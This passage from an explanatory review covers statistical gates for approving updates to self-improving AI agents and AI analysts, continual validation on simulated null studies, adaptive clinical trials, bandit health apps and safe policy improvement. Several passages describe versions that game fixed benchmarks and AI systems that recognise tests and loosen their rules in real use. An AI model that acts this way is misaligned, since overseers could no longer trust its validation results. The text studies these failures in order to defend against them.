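In a simulation with ten candidates per series, half of the candidates were harmful, with a true effect of −0.10, and the evaluator overrated every candidate by 0.25. Without the correction, the gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 series, which is about the number of series expected to contain one. With the correction, it accepted no harmful candidates, but it accepted only 66% of the good ones when each sample had 5,000 tasks. With 20,000 tasks per sample, it accepted all of the good ones.

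The correction depends on a representative second sample. When Lonkar made the evaluator's bias 0.25 on the test tasks but only 0.05 on the calibration tasks, the gate accepted a harmful candidate in every series. The method also needs many tasks. By Lonkar's planning formula, detecting a gain 0.10 above the required minimum in the first candidate takes 67,651 calibration tasks for each quality measured, plus 16,913 test tasks. Few teams could pay people to judge that many, so the method is realistic mainly where the reference is an automatic check that is too slow or expensive for everyday use. Lonkar has not tested the method on a real agent.

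The same framework limits slow decline in abilities that an update was not meant to change. The developers name these abilities in advance, and every candidate must stay within a set margin of a fixed reference version on each of them. This prevents bio-creep as long as the reference stays the same. To replace an outdated reference, the developers must test the new one against the old one, with a separate margin and a separate share of the error budget. These margins add up. If each candidate may be two points worse than the reference, and the developers have replaced the reference three times with a margin of one point each, an ability may have fallen by up to five points since the start. The framework therefore allows some decline, but anyone can calculate the worst case from the record.

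A candidate that passes gets only a small share of real work at first, and it may not change itself during that period. Otherwise the version being observed would no longer be the one that passed the test. If something goes wrong, the old version is easy to restore, but restoring it can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

### A gate inside a working agent

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a gate of this kind into a coding agent. The underlying language model stays frozen, and the agent changes the instructions, tools and step limits around it. The agent writes tests from each bug report and keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired code. It uses these tests to guide its work and has no access to the project's official tests before the final grading.

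The gate extends the Statistical Gödel Machine in two ways. First, it divides the error budget into shares on a different schedule. Sengupta had to correct the obvious formula, δ/[2k × ln²(k + 1)], because its shares add up to 1.69 times the budget, which would have turned a nominal 5% limit into 8.5%. Second, the gate subtracts an allowance for how an edit changes the agent's future data. For example, an agent that starts editing files sooner will produce different records for its next round of learning. The allowance depends on how strongly edits change the data, and Sengupta assumes a value for this because there is no reliable way to estimate it while the agent runs.

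Sengupta took each statistical component from published work, where the proofs assume that the data come from outside the system. In this agent, some of the data come from the agent itself. Sengupta leaves as open conjectures whether the guarantees still hold in that case and whether the components are safe in combination.

The experiments can't settle the matter either. Sengupta tested the agent on 52 real software bugs. It fixed 29 with all the self-improvement components switched off, and 36 with only the gate and its proposed edits switched on. But the gate accepted no edits, so the agent ran in the same configuration both times, and the difference of seven must be chance. The full system fixed 34, and Sengupta credits the extra five to the other components, although chance alone had already produced a larger difference. The full system also ran without the gate, because one round of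 testing edits took about 90 minutes and everything else together took about seven minutes.

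## Testing each AI version on simulated data with no real effect

The update gates described so far test whether a new version scores higher than the old one. They can approve the wrong updates when the system is an AI analyst, an agent that receives a study's data, chooses and runs an analysis, and reports a verdict such as "this feature increases sales". An update that makes the analyst more likely to report an effect will make it detect more real effects but also make more false claims, and an analyst that reported an effect in every study would detect every real effect (100% power).

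Changing the language model can have this effect. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an agent that tests a hypothesis through a series of analyses and combines the results as e-values. On hypotheses about genes, at a 10% significance level, the agent had an 8% false-positive rate and 58% power when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives rose to 78% and power to 84%, so the swap would have passed a gate that measured only power. The e-value arithmetic was the same, but it limits errors only if each analysis is relevant and its p-value is valid. With the smaller model, at least one of these conditions evidently failed. Both models are long out of date.

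*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) instead proposes limiting the false-positive rate of the AI analyst's own decisions. Its method, continual validation, runs each new version on simulated studies with no real effect and counts how often it reports an effect. Sponsors of complex drug trials use the same kind of simulation. An update can pass even if it is useless or lowers statistical power. Developers who want to exclude such updates can also require evidence of improvement, which doesn't weaken the limit on false positives.

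### Why simpler checks fail

Testing each of the analyst's tools separately isn't enough, because choosing among valid tests after seeing the data can create extra false positives. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that AI agents can run many plausible analyses quickly and cheaply. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two tests each have an error rate near 5%, but an analyst that tries the second whenever the first fails has an error rate of 5.9%. With ten tests, the rate could reach 50% in the worst case.

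The FDA's rule for highly variable drugs has this problem. It switches between two criteria depending on how much the original drug's effect appears to vary within a person. If each criterion is correct on its side of the switch point, the false-positive rate just below that point reaches 12% in studies with 48 volunteers.

Developers could test each complete version on new simulated data, with 95% confidence each time. But if every version were slightly over the error limit, the chance of approving at least one would pass 50% after 14 updates. If developers instead reused one stored set of simulated studies, a version could pass by giving the same results as a valid analysis on every stored study and claiming an effect on all others. It would then be wrong every time on new data with no effect.

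### How continual validation works

Anyone may propose an update, including the AI analyst itself. The developers first freeze the new version, including its language model, prompts, tools, code and thresholds. They then simulate new studies under a set of null scenarios. One scenario might have 36 volunteers, 10% dropout and a drug exactly at the limit of what counts as equivalent. If the new version uses information that the existing scenarios hold constant, the developers add scenarios that vary it.

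The main experiments used 500,000 simulated studies per scenario. Suppose the first update produces a false positive in 21,500 of one scenario's studies, or 4.3%. The exact upper confidence limit on its error rate is then about 4.39%. The update replaces the old version only if this limit is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The proposer receives the verdict and the name of the scenario with the highest limit.

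Testing several scenarios requires no correction for their number, because a bad version has too high an error rate in at least one of them and would have to pass that one to be approved.

The computer also runs a fixed reference analysis on the same simulated studies. This is usually the standard test in the field at a stricter level, such as 4%. The comparison gives another upper limit on the new version's error rate:

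limit on the reference's error rate + upper limit on false positives added − lower limit on false positives removed.

The computer uses whichever limit is lower, which can greatly reduce the number of simulated studies needed. A version with a 4% error rate needs about 28,000 simulated studies per scenario to pass reliably on its own results, but 1,414 are enough if it never claims an effect where the reference doesn't. The computer compares every version with the same reference, so small increases in the error rate can't build up as they do in bio-creep.

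### From 5% to 4.52%

The target is a false-positive rate of at most 5% in each study. Continual validation also has a lifetime risk, here 0.5%, which limits the probability of ever approving a version whose error rate is above the validation level, α′. In the worst case, such a version would make a false claim every time. Otherwise the error rate is at most α′, so the chance of a false positive in any one study with no effect is at most

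0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × α′.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives α′ = 0.045/0.995, or 0.0452. The limit applies to each study separately, so an analyst that judges 100 useless features may still recommend up to five of them on average.

The lifetime risk is an error budget. One-fifth of it, 0.1%, covers possible mistakes in measuring the reference's error rate. The updates share the remaining 0.4%, and update r gets

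δᵣ = 0.004 × 6/(π²r²).

The shares never total more than 0.4%, however many updates there are, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. As in the Statistical Gödel Machine, a failed attempt still uses its share.

| Update | Share of the risk | Total used, including the 0.1% | Highest simulated error rate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243% | 0.343% | 4.43% |
| 2 | 0.061% | 0.404% | 4.42% |
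| 3 | 0.027% | 0.431% | 4.42% |
| 10 | 0.0024% | 0.477% | 4.40% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002% | 0.4998% | 4.35% |

The last column assumes 500,000 simulated studies per scenario and no help from the reference analysis. The thousandth update's share is a millionth of the first one's, but its threshold is only 0.08 percentage points lower. Such strict tests are practical because simulating studies takes little computation.

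A new version may be used only for studies whose data arrive after its approval. Otherwise, somebody could look at a finished study and write a version that reports an effect on that exact dataset, and new simulations would almost never detect this. Each study also gets only one run. Language models can answer differently each time, so running a version three times and counting any positive result could raise a 4.5% error rate to 13%.

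### Replacing the language model without new simulations

Different AI models can reach different but defensible conclusions from identical data, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). Sun and colleagues gave models studies on which two valid analyses disagreed, without saying which analysis was the main one. Claude Haiku 4.5 referred 35 of 200 such studies to a human, while Claude Opus 5 referred 198. When the instructions added pressure from a sponsor, Haiku referred 99 and Opus referred 2. Referring a study to a human can't raise the AI analyst's own false-positive rate, but a new model might behave differently in other ways.

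Developers can avoid testing every model if their software restricts the model to a fixed set of paths, each ending in a decision that ordinary code calculates from the data. The model may choose the path, but it may not calculate any number that affects the decision. Developers then validate the "any-path rule", which claims an effect whenever at least one path would lead to that claim. However the model chooses its path, it can claim an effect only when the any-path rule does too, so its error rate is at most that of the rule. Developers can later replace the model or rewrite its prompt without new simulations, as long as the paths stay the same.

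In a simulated survival trial, the two paths were a standard test and one that gives late deaths more weight, each at the 2% level. The error rate was 3.4% under the any-path rule, 2.2% when choosing the path by a coin flip, and 2.4% when choosing it by a diagnostic check on the data. Always taking whichever path claimed an effect also gave 3.4%.

Testing only the code also makes validation affordable. One complete run of the bioequivalence agent cost about $1.50, so 500,000 runs for a single scenario would have cost $750,000. To check that the code represented the agent, the team compared the code's decisions with the agent's in 14 cases, most of them chosen because a small error would change the verdict, and all 14 matched. But an agent that writes its own analysis code for each study, like Huang and colleagues' agent, has no fixed set of paths to validate.

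### Two analysts and five ways to approve updates

In the first experiment, the analyst decided whether a generic drug was bioequivalent to the original. The null hypothesis was that the ratio of the amounts of the two drugs reaching the blood lay outside the permitted range, normally 0.80 to 1.25. The experiment used up to 936 null scenarios, based on ten real studies and artificial data. In the second experiment, the analyst used up to 14 days of data to decide whether a new feature in a shopping app increased the share of users who bought something. This experiment used up to 64 null scenarios.

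A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acted as the developer. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a changed setting or a new decision rule to make the analyst more useful. The team ran this process 20 times for each of five approval methods, one of which approved every proposal.

The "improvement test" approved an update if it clearly raised power, following Sengupta's gate and REUSE, an earlier method from Sun and colleagues. The static benchmark checked error rates on one stored set of simulated studies, with 95% confidence each time.

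*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes the remaining alternative to continual validation. Developers start with a fixed list of settings, such as thresholds for an image classifier. For each setting, they test the null hypothesis that its error rate is too high, controlling the familywise error rate over the whole list. They may then use any setting that passes, even if they use the same data to pick the most useful one.

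One way to control that rate is to order the settings in advance, test each at the full significance level and stop at the first failure. This is much like the gate-keeping that Feng and colleagues use for medical software. For bioequivalence, the list had all 320 combinations of the analyst's settings. A newly written decision rule could never pass because it wasn't on the list.

The table compares average final power with that of an oracle, an ideal method that used accurate estimates of every version's error rate and power to approve only valid improvements.

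| Method | Bioequivalence: highest error rate | Runs that exceeded 5% | Power, as share of oracle's | Product tests: highest error rate | Runs that exceeded 5% | Power, as share of oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 9.8% | 20 of 20 | 129% | 18.3% | 12 of 20 | 107% |
| Improvement test | 9.8% | 20 of 20 | 134% | 81.7% | 19 of 20 | 255% |
| Static benchmark | 6.0% | 4 of 20 | 90% | 4.4% | 0 of 20 | 98% |
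| Learn then Test | 4.5% | 0 of 20 | 52% | 4.3% | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Continual validation | 4.5% | 0 of 20 | 82% | 4.4% | 0 of 20 | 96% |

The versions the improvement test approved had more power, as its designers intended. But in the product tests, it approved one version that checked the results every day and launched the feature if any of several measures or groups of users looked good enough. That version would have launched a useless feature up to 82% of the time.

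The static benchmark worked for the product tests because all six updates that would have exceeded 5% did so in scenarios it had stored. It also ended with slightly more power than continual validation. In the bioequivalence experiment, the bad versions that the static benchmark approved exceeded 5% only in scenarios missing from its set, mostly near the point where the permitted range begins to widen for highly variable drugs. Continual validation added those scenarios when an update began to use the observed variability. The experiments are therefore better evidence for adding scenarios than for drawing new data each time, although the proof depends on the new data.

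Continual validation also let the developer learn from its failures. In one product run, it proposed launching a feature on the first day that the results were significant. This failed validation, with an upper limit of 17% on the false positive rate. The developer later arrived at what was in effect an alpha-spending rule, which required a p-value below 0.0004 on days 4 to 13 and below 0.0414 on day 14. This rule passed with an upper limit of 4.16%.

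The strict limit caused few clear mistakes. In the bioequivalence experiment, continual validation rejected 81 of 198 updates. Of these, 62 were truly above 4.52% and 19 were too close to tell. Average power was 55%, against 67% for the oracle. Each validation simulated about 447 million studies and took around 18 minutes on one graphics processor. With a fifth as many simulated studies, power fell from 82% to 74% of the oracle's.

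With only 20 runs per method, the evidence for the 0.5% lifetime risk is again the proof.

### Studies outside the simulations

The proof covers only the null scenarios that the developers simulated. Sun and colleagues also measured the approved bioequivalence versions in 690 other scenarios. Every version's error rate was at or below 5% in at least 666 of them, but the highest rate was 5.8%. Rates exceeded 5% only in scenarios where all the dropouts had unusually high or low first measurements. In a later experiment, this kind of dropout raised the rate to 6.5%.

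A proposer can also exploit a fixed set of scenarios. The simulations covered studies with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. The team wrote four updates that left the analysis unchanged at those sizes but loosened it at some or all others. With only the fixed scenarios, continual validation approved all four updates in each of three runs, and error rates at other sizes reached 9.8%. When the computer also drew random scenarios after each freeze, continual validation rejected all four updates every time. In 20 ordinary runs, power was 79% of the oracle's with the random scenarios, close to the 82% without them.

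Testing on random scenarios gives a weaker guarantee than a proof for every possible study. With the numbers used here, the probability is at least 99% that every approved version keeps its error rate within 4.52% in all the fixed scenarios and in at least 95% of the scenarios the generator can draw, weighted by how often it draws them. An approved version could still have a high error rate in a kind of study the generator rarely draws. The generator also excluded studies in which dropout depended on a volunteer's results, because even the starting version's error rate exceeded 5% in them.

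The Tilt-Bound that Yang and colleagues developed for drug trials could cover some of the gaps between fixed scenarios, such as small differences in variability. It couldn't cover a change from 24 volunteers to 30, because studies of different sizes never produce the same data.

The guarantee holds for real studies only if their data follow one of the simulated scenarios and the version can't tell simulated studies from real ones. Scenarios built from real studies reuse the same volunteers, so a version might notice repeated measurements. The team added a little random noise to prevent exact repeats. But some AI systems can recognise tests, and a version that still recognised the simulations could follow strict rules there and looser ones in real use. Restricting the language model to allowed paths removes this risk from its choices, because the guarantee covers every choice, but the code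 on those paths could still behave differently in simulations.

Continual validation also requires developers to simulate the null hypothesis of the decision being made, which is much easier for a drug comparison than for open-ended work. An approved version is not allowed to use what it learns in one study in the next, because it would then become a new version after every study and need validation each time.

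## Policies that learn while they act

Continual validation stops an AI analyst from learning between studies, but some systems are designed to learn while in use. A health app can use each day's results to learn when a reminder is likely to help, and a clinical trial can send more of its patients to the treatment that is doing better. Each follows a policy, a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation, and revises it during use, so there is no frozen version to approve.

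### More patients for the leading treatment

In 1933 William Thompson suggested giving each patient the new treatment with a probability equal to the Bayesian probability that it is the better one. Suppose 5 of 10 patients have recovered on the new treatment and 3 of 10 on the old one. If all recovery rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the new treatment now has an 81% chance of being better, so the next patient has an 81% chance of getting it. Adjusting these probabilities as results come in is called response-adaptive randomisation. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that Thompson's rule has become very popular in machine learning. It is one of many bandit algorithms, which are named after slot machines because a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while paying for every play.

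Two extra recoveries are weak evidence for an 81% share. Granholm and colleagues recommend starting with a period of fixed allocation, setting minimum and maximum probabilities, and "softening" the raw probabilities by raising them to a power below 1 and rescaling. Taking square roots, for example, turns 81% into 67%. Without such limits, early luck can skew later allocation toward the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 200-patient trials in which Thompson's rule had up to a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one.

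The best-known failure used a different rule. In 1985 doctors tested ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, on newborns whose lungs were failing. They drew each baby's treatment from an urn that started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. When a baby survived, they added a ball for the treatment it had received, and when a baby died, they added one for the other. The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional care and died. The next ten all got ECMO and survived.

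With only one control patient, the strength of this evidence depends on the choice of reference set. If the outcomes are held fixed, so that the second baby dies and the others live whatever their treatment, the urn would produce the allocation that occurred 1 time in 26, or 3.8%. But among allocations with exactly one baby in conventional care, the chance that it is the baby who died is 62%. This figure is high because a surviving baby would have added a ball for conventional care and made a second such baby more likely. Ignoring the urn and treating all 12 babies as equally likely to be the single control gives 8.3%. Each calculation is correct for its own reference set.

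The doubts led to a second ECMO trial with fixed randomisation. According to Robertson and colleagues, the controversy also kept most investigators away from response-adaptive randomisation for the next 20 years.

### When patients' prospects change

As an earlier example showed, a useless treatment can look good if care improves during a trial and the treatment gets more of the later patients. The effect on the false-positive rate can be large. For example, a trial might compare two equally good treatments in 200 patients. The organisers split the first 100 patients equally, then give 80 of the next 100 whichever treatment is ahead. At the end, they apply the ordinary z-test to all 200 patients at the one-sided 2.5% level. In the first half, 30% of patients recover.

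| Recovery rate in the second half | Approximate chance of declaring the new treatment better |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5% |
| 35% | 4% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 13% |

A trend in the recovery rate affects other rules differently. *Response adaptive designs for binary responses* (2017) simulated trials of 100 patients, tested at the 5% level. Robertson and colleagues report that a softened version of Thompson's rule had a false-positive rate of about 9% with no trend, and almost 15% when the recovery rate rose by 24 points. The false-positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% under a rule that puts the trial's own patients first. It stayed just above 5% throughout under a rule designed to preserve power.

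According to the simulation study, only changes of more than about 25 points are a serious concern. That threshold seems too lenient for a trial with a 2.5% limit, since a 10-point change more than doubles the error rate in the table. Smaller trends are also common in practice. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) cites a survey that found moderate trends in many large cancer trials.

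One remedy is a randomisation test, which holds every patient's outcome and place in the queue fixed, reruns the allocation program thousands of times, and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. If the treatment affects nobody, the test is valid under any time trend, because each rerun contains the same trend. It can lose a lot of power, especially when the allocation probabilities vary widely.

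Comparing the treatments within each period, the remedy described earlier, also reduces power somewhat. In the example, an 80-to-20 split makes the second half less informative, so the 200 patients provide as much information as 164 split evenly. Trials with several new treatments can also protect the control group's share and adapt only the rest. *Operationalizing Allocation Probability Tests* (2026) gives guidance on tests that use the allocation probabilities as evidence, and *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) deals with rules designed to maximise power.

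Peter Thall, a biostatistician who has studied response-adaptive randomisation, advises anyone offered such a design to "Just Say No". Michael Proschan and Scott Evans also discourage its use, because they think the problems outweigh any benefit to patients. Defenders reply that many criticisms apply to Thompson's rule and not to newer rules. The FDA says that response-adaptive randomisation does not generally raise the false-positive rate if the analysis takes the design into account, but it acknowledges that the arguments for using it are controversial.

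With two treatments, the critics have the better case. Moving away from an even split usually gives the trial less information, so it needs more patients, and people outside it wait longer for an answer. With three or more treatments, the trial can move patients away from a poor treatment and still compare a good one with the control. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations with three treatments in which a suitable rule raised power by 2 to 4 percentage points.

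### Estimates from data an algorithm collected

Even without a time trend, a bandit algorithm distorts simple averages. Suppose half of all patients respond to a treatment. The first patient gets the treatment, and the second gets it with probability 80% if the first responds and 20% if not. If this trial is repeated many times, the response rates among treated patients in each trial average 42.5% instead of 50%. The average is too low because a chance high result usually leads to more data, which tend to correct it, but a chance low result often doesn't.

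Robertson and colleagues give the general formula. If N is the number of patients who get a treatment and p̂ is their observed response rate, then

bias of p̂ = −covariance(N, p̂) / average of N.

In the example, the covariance is 0.1125 and the average N is 1.5, so the bias is −7.5 percentage points. The bias shrinks in large samples.

Thompson's rule also causes a problem for significance tests when two treatments are equally good. It may not settle on an even split, and may send most patients to one treatment in one trial and to the other in the next. The ordinary test relies on each treatment's share settling at a fixed value between 0 and 1 as the trial grows, so its z-score may not follow the bell curve even with thousands of patients.

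An analyst can remove the bias by dividing each response by the probability that the patient would get the treatment. A responder who had a 20% chance then counts as five, and one who had an 80% chance counts as 1.25. In the example, the sum of the weighted responses divided by the total number of patients averages exactly 50%. The algorithm has to record the probabilities as it runs so that the analyst knows them, and none may be zero.

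The disadvantage is that the weighted estimate is noisy. If the first patient doesn't respond, and the second gets the treatment despite a low chance of being assigned it and responds, the estimate is 250%. In 2021 Vitor Hadad and colleagues showed how to reduce this noise by giving less weight to periods when a treatment was unlikely to be assigned. With suitable weights, the estimate follows the bell curve in large samples, and ordinary confidence intervals work again.

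If an algorithm pools data from many people, one person's results affect how it treats the others. The usual variance formulas assume that people are independent, so they can make an estimate look too precise. Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy developed a corrected variance that includes the uncertainty in what the algorithm learned. The correction requires a policy that changes smoothly with the data, so that a tiny difference in one person's results doesn't abruptly change everybody else's treatment.

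### HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, its algorithm decides whether to suggest a walk, then counts the user's steps over the next 30 minutes. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. The team fixed the possible actions, the information the algorithm could use, its starting assumptions and the method of updating. Only the estimated effects of a suggestion, and so the probability of sending one, changed during use.

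The team used data from an earlier study in which 37 adults received suggestions at random for 42 days. It simulated each participant by replaying their recorded circumstances and the unexplained variation in their step counts, then adding an estimated effect of suggestions. The team built and tuned the algorithm on two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that each participant was in the test group once. The algorithm beat standard Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37, partly because it allowed for users growing tired of frequent messages. But the simulator and the algorithm both used a linear model for the effect of a suggestion, so the team could not learn much from the simulation about users who respond in some other way.

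In early use, eight people took an average of 125 more steps after each decision time than in their first week, before they had the app. This comparison can't separate the algorithm's contribution from the novelty of the app.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, asked whether the algorithm had learned anything about its 91 users. The algorithm always kept the probability of a suggestion between 20% and 80%, which preserved some randomness for this kind of analysis. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, it had forecast a benefit from suggestions on at least 90% of days or on at most 10%. The team reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of these users in which suggestions had no effect. About a fifth of the simulated trials produced more than 18 such users.

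When the team counted only users with consistent forecasts of benefit, it found 17, more than in any of the 500 simulations. Splitting the count after the combined result looked unremarkable raises the risk of a false positive, but correcting for two tests would hardly matter here. For individual users, 13 of the original 18 patterns were hard to explain by chance, and the other five were not. The data also did not support the designers' belief that a user's engagement with the app would help the algorithm personalise its suggestions.

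### Oralytics

Oralytics prompts people to brush their teeth. Its trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024, and gave each an electric toothbrush with sensors. The Oralytics algorithm made two decisions a day for each participant over 70 days, and updated one shared policy every Sunday. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, explain that the funder required the whole intervention, including the algorithm, to be registered beforehand. Engineers therefore could not improve the algorithm informally during the trial.

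Registration limited the algorithm to learning whether to send a prompt, not when to send it. Participants gave their usual brushing times before they started, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) points out that these times stayed fixed even if people's habits changed.

The team again chose the design by simulation. The simulations drew partly on an earlier study that recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) notes that nobody in that study received any messages, so its data could not show how people respond to a prompt. In every simulated environment, one shared policy did better than a separate policy for each person. After the trial, the team repeated the comparison on a simulator built from the trial data. Average brushing quality, measured in seconds, was 69.7 with the shared policy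 and 69.4 with separate ones, a small difference but too consistent to be chance.

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) set out the monitoring plan in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. It sorts problems by severity. A red problem, such as far too many prompts, threatens participants or the value of the data. A yellow one stops the algorithm learning or personalising, and a green one needs documenting for the later analysis. The plan also fixed a response to each likely failure:

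| Failure | Planned fallback |
|---|---|
| The phone can't get new instructions | Use the last schedule it received, which covers the rest of the 70 days |
| The system can't build a schedule | Send each prompt with probability 50% |
| New data are missing or malformed | Store them, but don't learn from them |

The trial needed all three. In November 2023 and again in January 2024, the algorithm's server failed for two days, affecting 23 and then 24 people, whose phones followed their stored schedules. Because the engineers had chosen these responses beforehand, they did not have to improvise changes to the algorithm. However, early in the trial, another part of the software timed out and sent some phones blank schedules, which staff noticed on a dashboard.

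*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares this experience with MiWaves, a trial of messages for young cannabis users. On the trial's first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm's list, and one person received a decision meant for another. Monitoring found no probability outside its limits in either trial. A proof about the learning rule would have covered those probabilities, but not the mix-up.

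To check what Oralytics had learned, the team examined 16 combinations of circumstances. For each one, it reran the algorithm in simulated trials where prompts had no effect in those circumstances. The team found good evidence that the algorithm had learned to prompt poor brushers in the evening if they had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. For poor brushers in the morning who had received more prompts, an equally suggestive trend was consistent with chance. The team had specified a separate analysis in advance to test whether the prompts improved brushing overall.

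### Changing the policy only after a safety test

HeartSteps and Oralytics acted on every update without first testing whether it was an improvement. In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a stricter approach, high-confidence policy improvement. The learner keeps its current policy while it gathers data, uses part of the data to design a new policy, and tests that policy on the rest. If the new policy fails the test, the learner keeps the current one.

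The test estimates how the new policy would have performed without trying it on anyone. For each past decision, G is the outcome and w is the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The lower limit on the new policy's performance is

average of (w × G) − t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted outcomes, n is their number, and t is about 1.65 for a 5% risk of error. The learner returns the new policy only if this limit is at least as high as the performance required.

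Suppose an app sends reminders half the time, and 50% of users take the intended action. A new policy would send reminders 80% of the time, so w is 1.6 when the app sent a reminder and 0.4 when it did not. The weighted average is 0.56 and s is 0.70. With 300 decisions, the lower limit is 0.494, which is below 0.50, so the app keeps its old policy. With 2,000 decisions, the lower limit is 0.534, so the new policy passes. This formula assumes that the average roughly follows a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality does not need that assumption, but it gives a lower limit of 0.516 for the same 2,000 decisions.

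Long sequences of decisions are much harder to handle, because the method multiplies the weights from each decision. If the outcome depends on ten decisions, data from 1,000 people give about as much information as data from 46 people who had followed the new policy. For the 140 decisions in Oralytics, the method would not be usable unless the new policy were almost the same as the old one.

In 2019 Thomas and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of machine learning under the name Seldonian algorithms. The user defines unacceptable behaviour and limits the probability that the algorithm returns a solution with that behaviour. The algorithm must be able to return "no solution found". In one experiment, the learner adjusted insulin doses for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, and a new policy was unacceptable if it made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard learning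 algorithm often returned unacceptable policies. The Seldonian algorithm kept the rate of such policies within the 5% limit, but needed more data before it returned any new policy.

The 5% applies to each attempt, so a learner that repeats the process needs an error budget, as an update gate for frozen versions does. Past data must also remain a good guide to the future. In 2020, Yash Chandak and colleagues relaxed this condition by forecasting each policy's performance from its past trend, which works if conditions change smoothly. In 2022, Ian Waudby-Smith and colleagues combined the same kind of weighting with confidence sequences. The resulting limits stay valid however often someone checks them, even if the policy that collects the data keeps changing.

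### The rule, the policies or the harm

HeartSteps gave each user a separate learner, so its 91 users produced 91 runs of one learning rule. If organisers assigned some users to that rule and others to a fixed schedule, an ordinary statistical test could show whether the rule is better on average, with the usual limit on false positives. The algorithm could keep learning during the trial because the rule for learning stays the same.

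In Oralytics, all participants shared one learner, so the trial produced only one run of the learning process. A randomised trial of such a system can show that people did better with that run than without it. It provides much weaker evidence about the next run, in which the first few participants might lead the learner to a different policy. Organisers could recruit several separate groups, each with its own learner, at much greater expense. Otherwise they have to assume that the policy would end up much the same each time. The Oralytics team tried to make this more likely by designing the learner so that the probability of sending a prompt changed smoothly with the evidence.

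Certifying each policy is even harder. HeartSteps updated each user's policy every night. Over 83 nights and 91 users, that made about 7,500 policies, each based on at most five new decisions. No safety test could distinguish a slightly better policy from a slightly worse one with so little data. A learner that tests every policy has to update rarely, and so loses much of the speed that made learning in use attractive.

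A limit on harm while learning requires the least evidence. With five decision times a day and a 20% to 80% probability of sending a suggestion at each, HeartSteps would send an always-available user between one and four suggestions a day on average, whatever it learned. Conservative bandit algorithms, introduced in 2016, limit the total loss relative to an existing policy. If the existing policy succeeds half the time and the permitted loss is 10%, the algorithm must, with high probability, keep its expected successes at 450 or more in the first 1,000 decisions. Using the existing policy builds up a margin above this minimum, which allows the algorithm to experiment. This is reasonable for reminders, where a wrong decision does little harm and later ones can make up for it, but it would not have helped in the ECMO trial, where a wrong decision could lead to a baby's death.

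## Does the guarantee carry over? The argument premise by premise

Every error limit described so far comes with a proof, and every proof has conditions. Drug regulators have had decades to learn how far those conditions hold in clinical trials. The case for certifying adaptive AI as they certify drugs rests on six premises:

1. Developers can write the harm they fear as a null hypothesis.
2. The test data represent future use.
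3. The update does not change the outcomes that testers judge it by.
4. The system cannot influence its evaluator.
5. The system behaves the same way in tests and in use.
6. The average error rate is the risk that matters.

If all six premises are true, a procedure that limits false positives also limits the risk of adopting a harmful update. They are fairly close to true for a program that reads X-rays, but not for an agent with a web browser and a company credit card.

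### Writing harm as a null hypothesis

For the X-ray program, the null hypothesis might be that the new version's sensitivity is at least five points below the old one's. For the agent, "this version will do no serious harm" doesn't refer to a quantity that testers can measure. Developers can test for the harms they think of, such as paying the wrong account or emailing a client's data to a stranger. An update could pass all these tests and still do damage in some other way. Lonkar lists harm through unmeasured actions among the things an error-budget theorem can't rule out.

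Thinking of harms to test for is harder than adding tests for them. By Lonkar's formula, going from two measures to 100 raises the number of tasks needed for each measure by only about 80% for the first candidate.

The best reply is to limit what the system can do. Lonkar's framework includes pass-or-fail checks, such as a list of permitted tools, that no task score can outweigh. An agent without access to payments can't pay the wrong account, whatever its error rate. But this protection comes from engineering, and the statistical certificate still covers only the harms that somebody named.

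### When the data drift

Drift is a change in the cases a system is used on, or in how those cases relate to the right answers. Feng trained a model on one hospital's records to predict deaths in intensive care and left it unchanged. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. So passing a test in the first year is weak evidence of how well a model will perform in the tenth, and refusing all updates isn't safe either.

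Feng's method for approving updates under drift lets the system refer a patient to a doctor instead of making a prediction, and counts each referral as a fixed loss. It runs several approval strategies side by side. One always refers the patient, one approves each new version immediately, and others test more carefully. After each batch of patients, the method multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ is a learning rate. When λ is 1.6, the weight of a strategy with a loss of 0.3 falls by about 27% relative to that of a strategy with a loss of 0.1.

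Because "always decline" is one of the strategies, the average loss can't rise far above the cost of declining. For m strategies and T batches, the classical limit, which allows any drift at all, is

(λ × cost of declining + ln(m)/T) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

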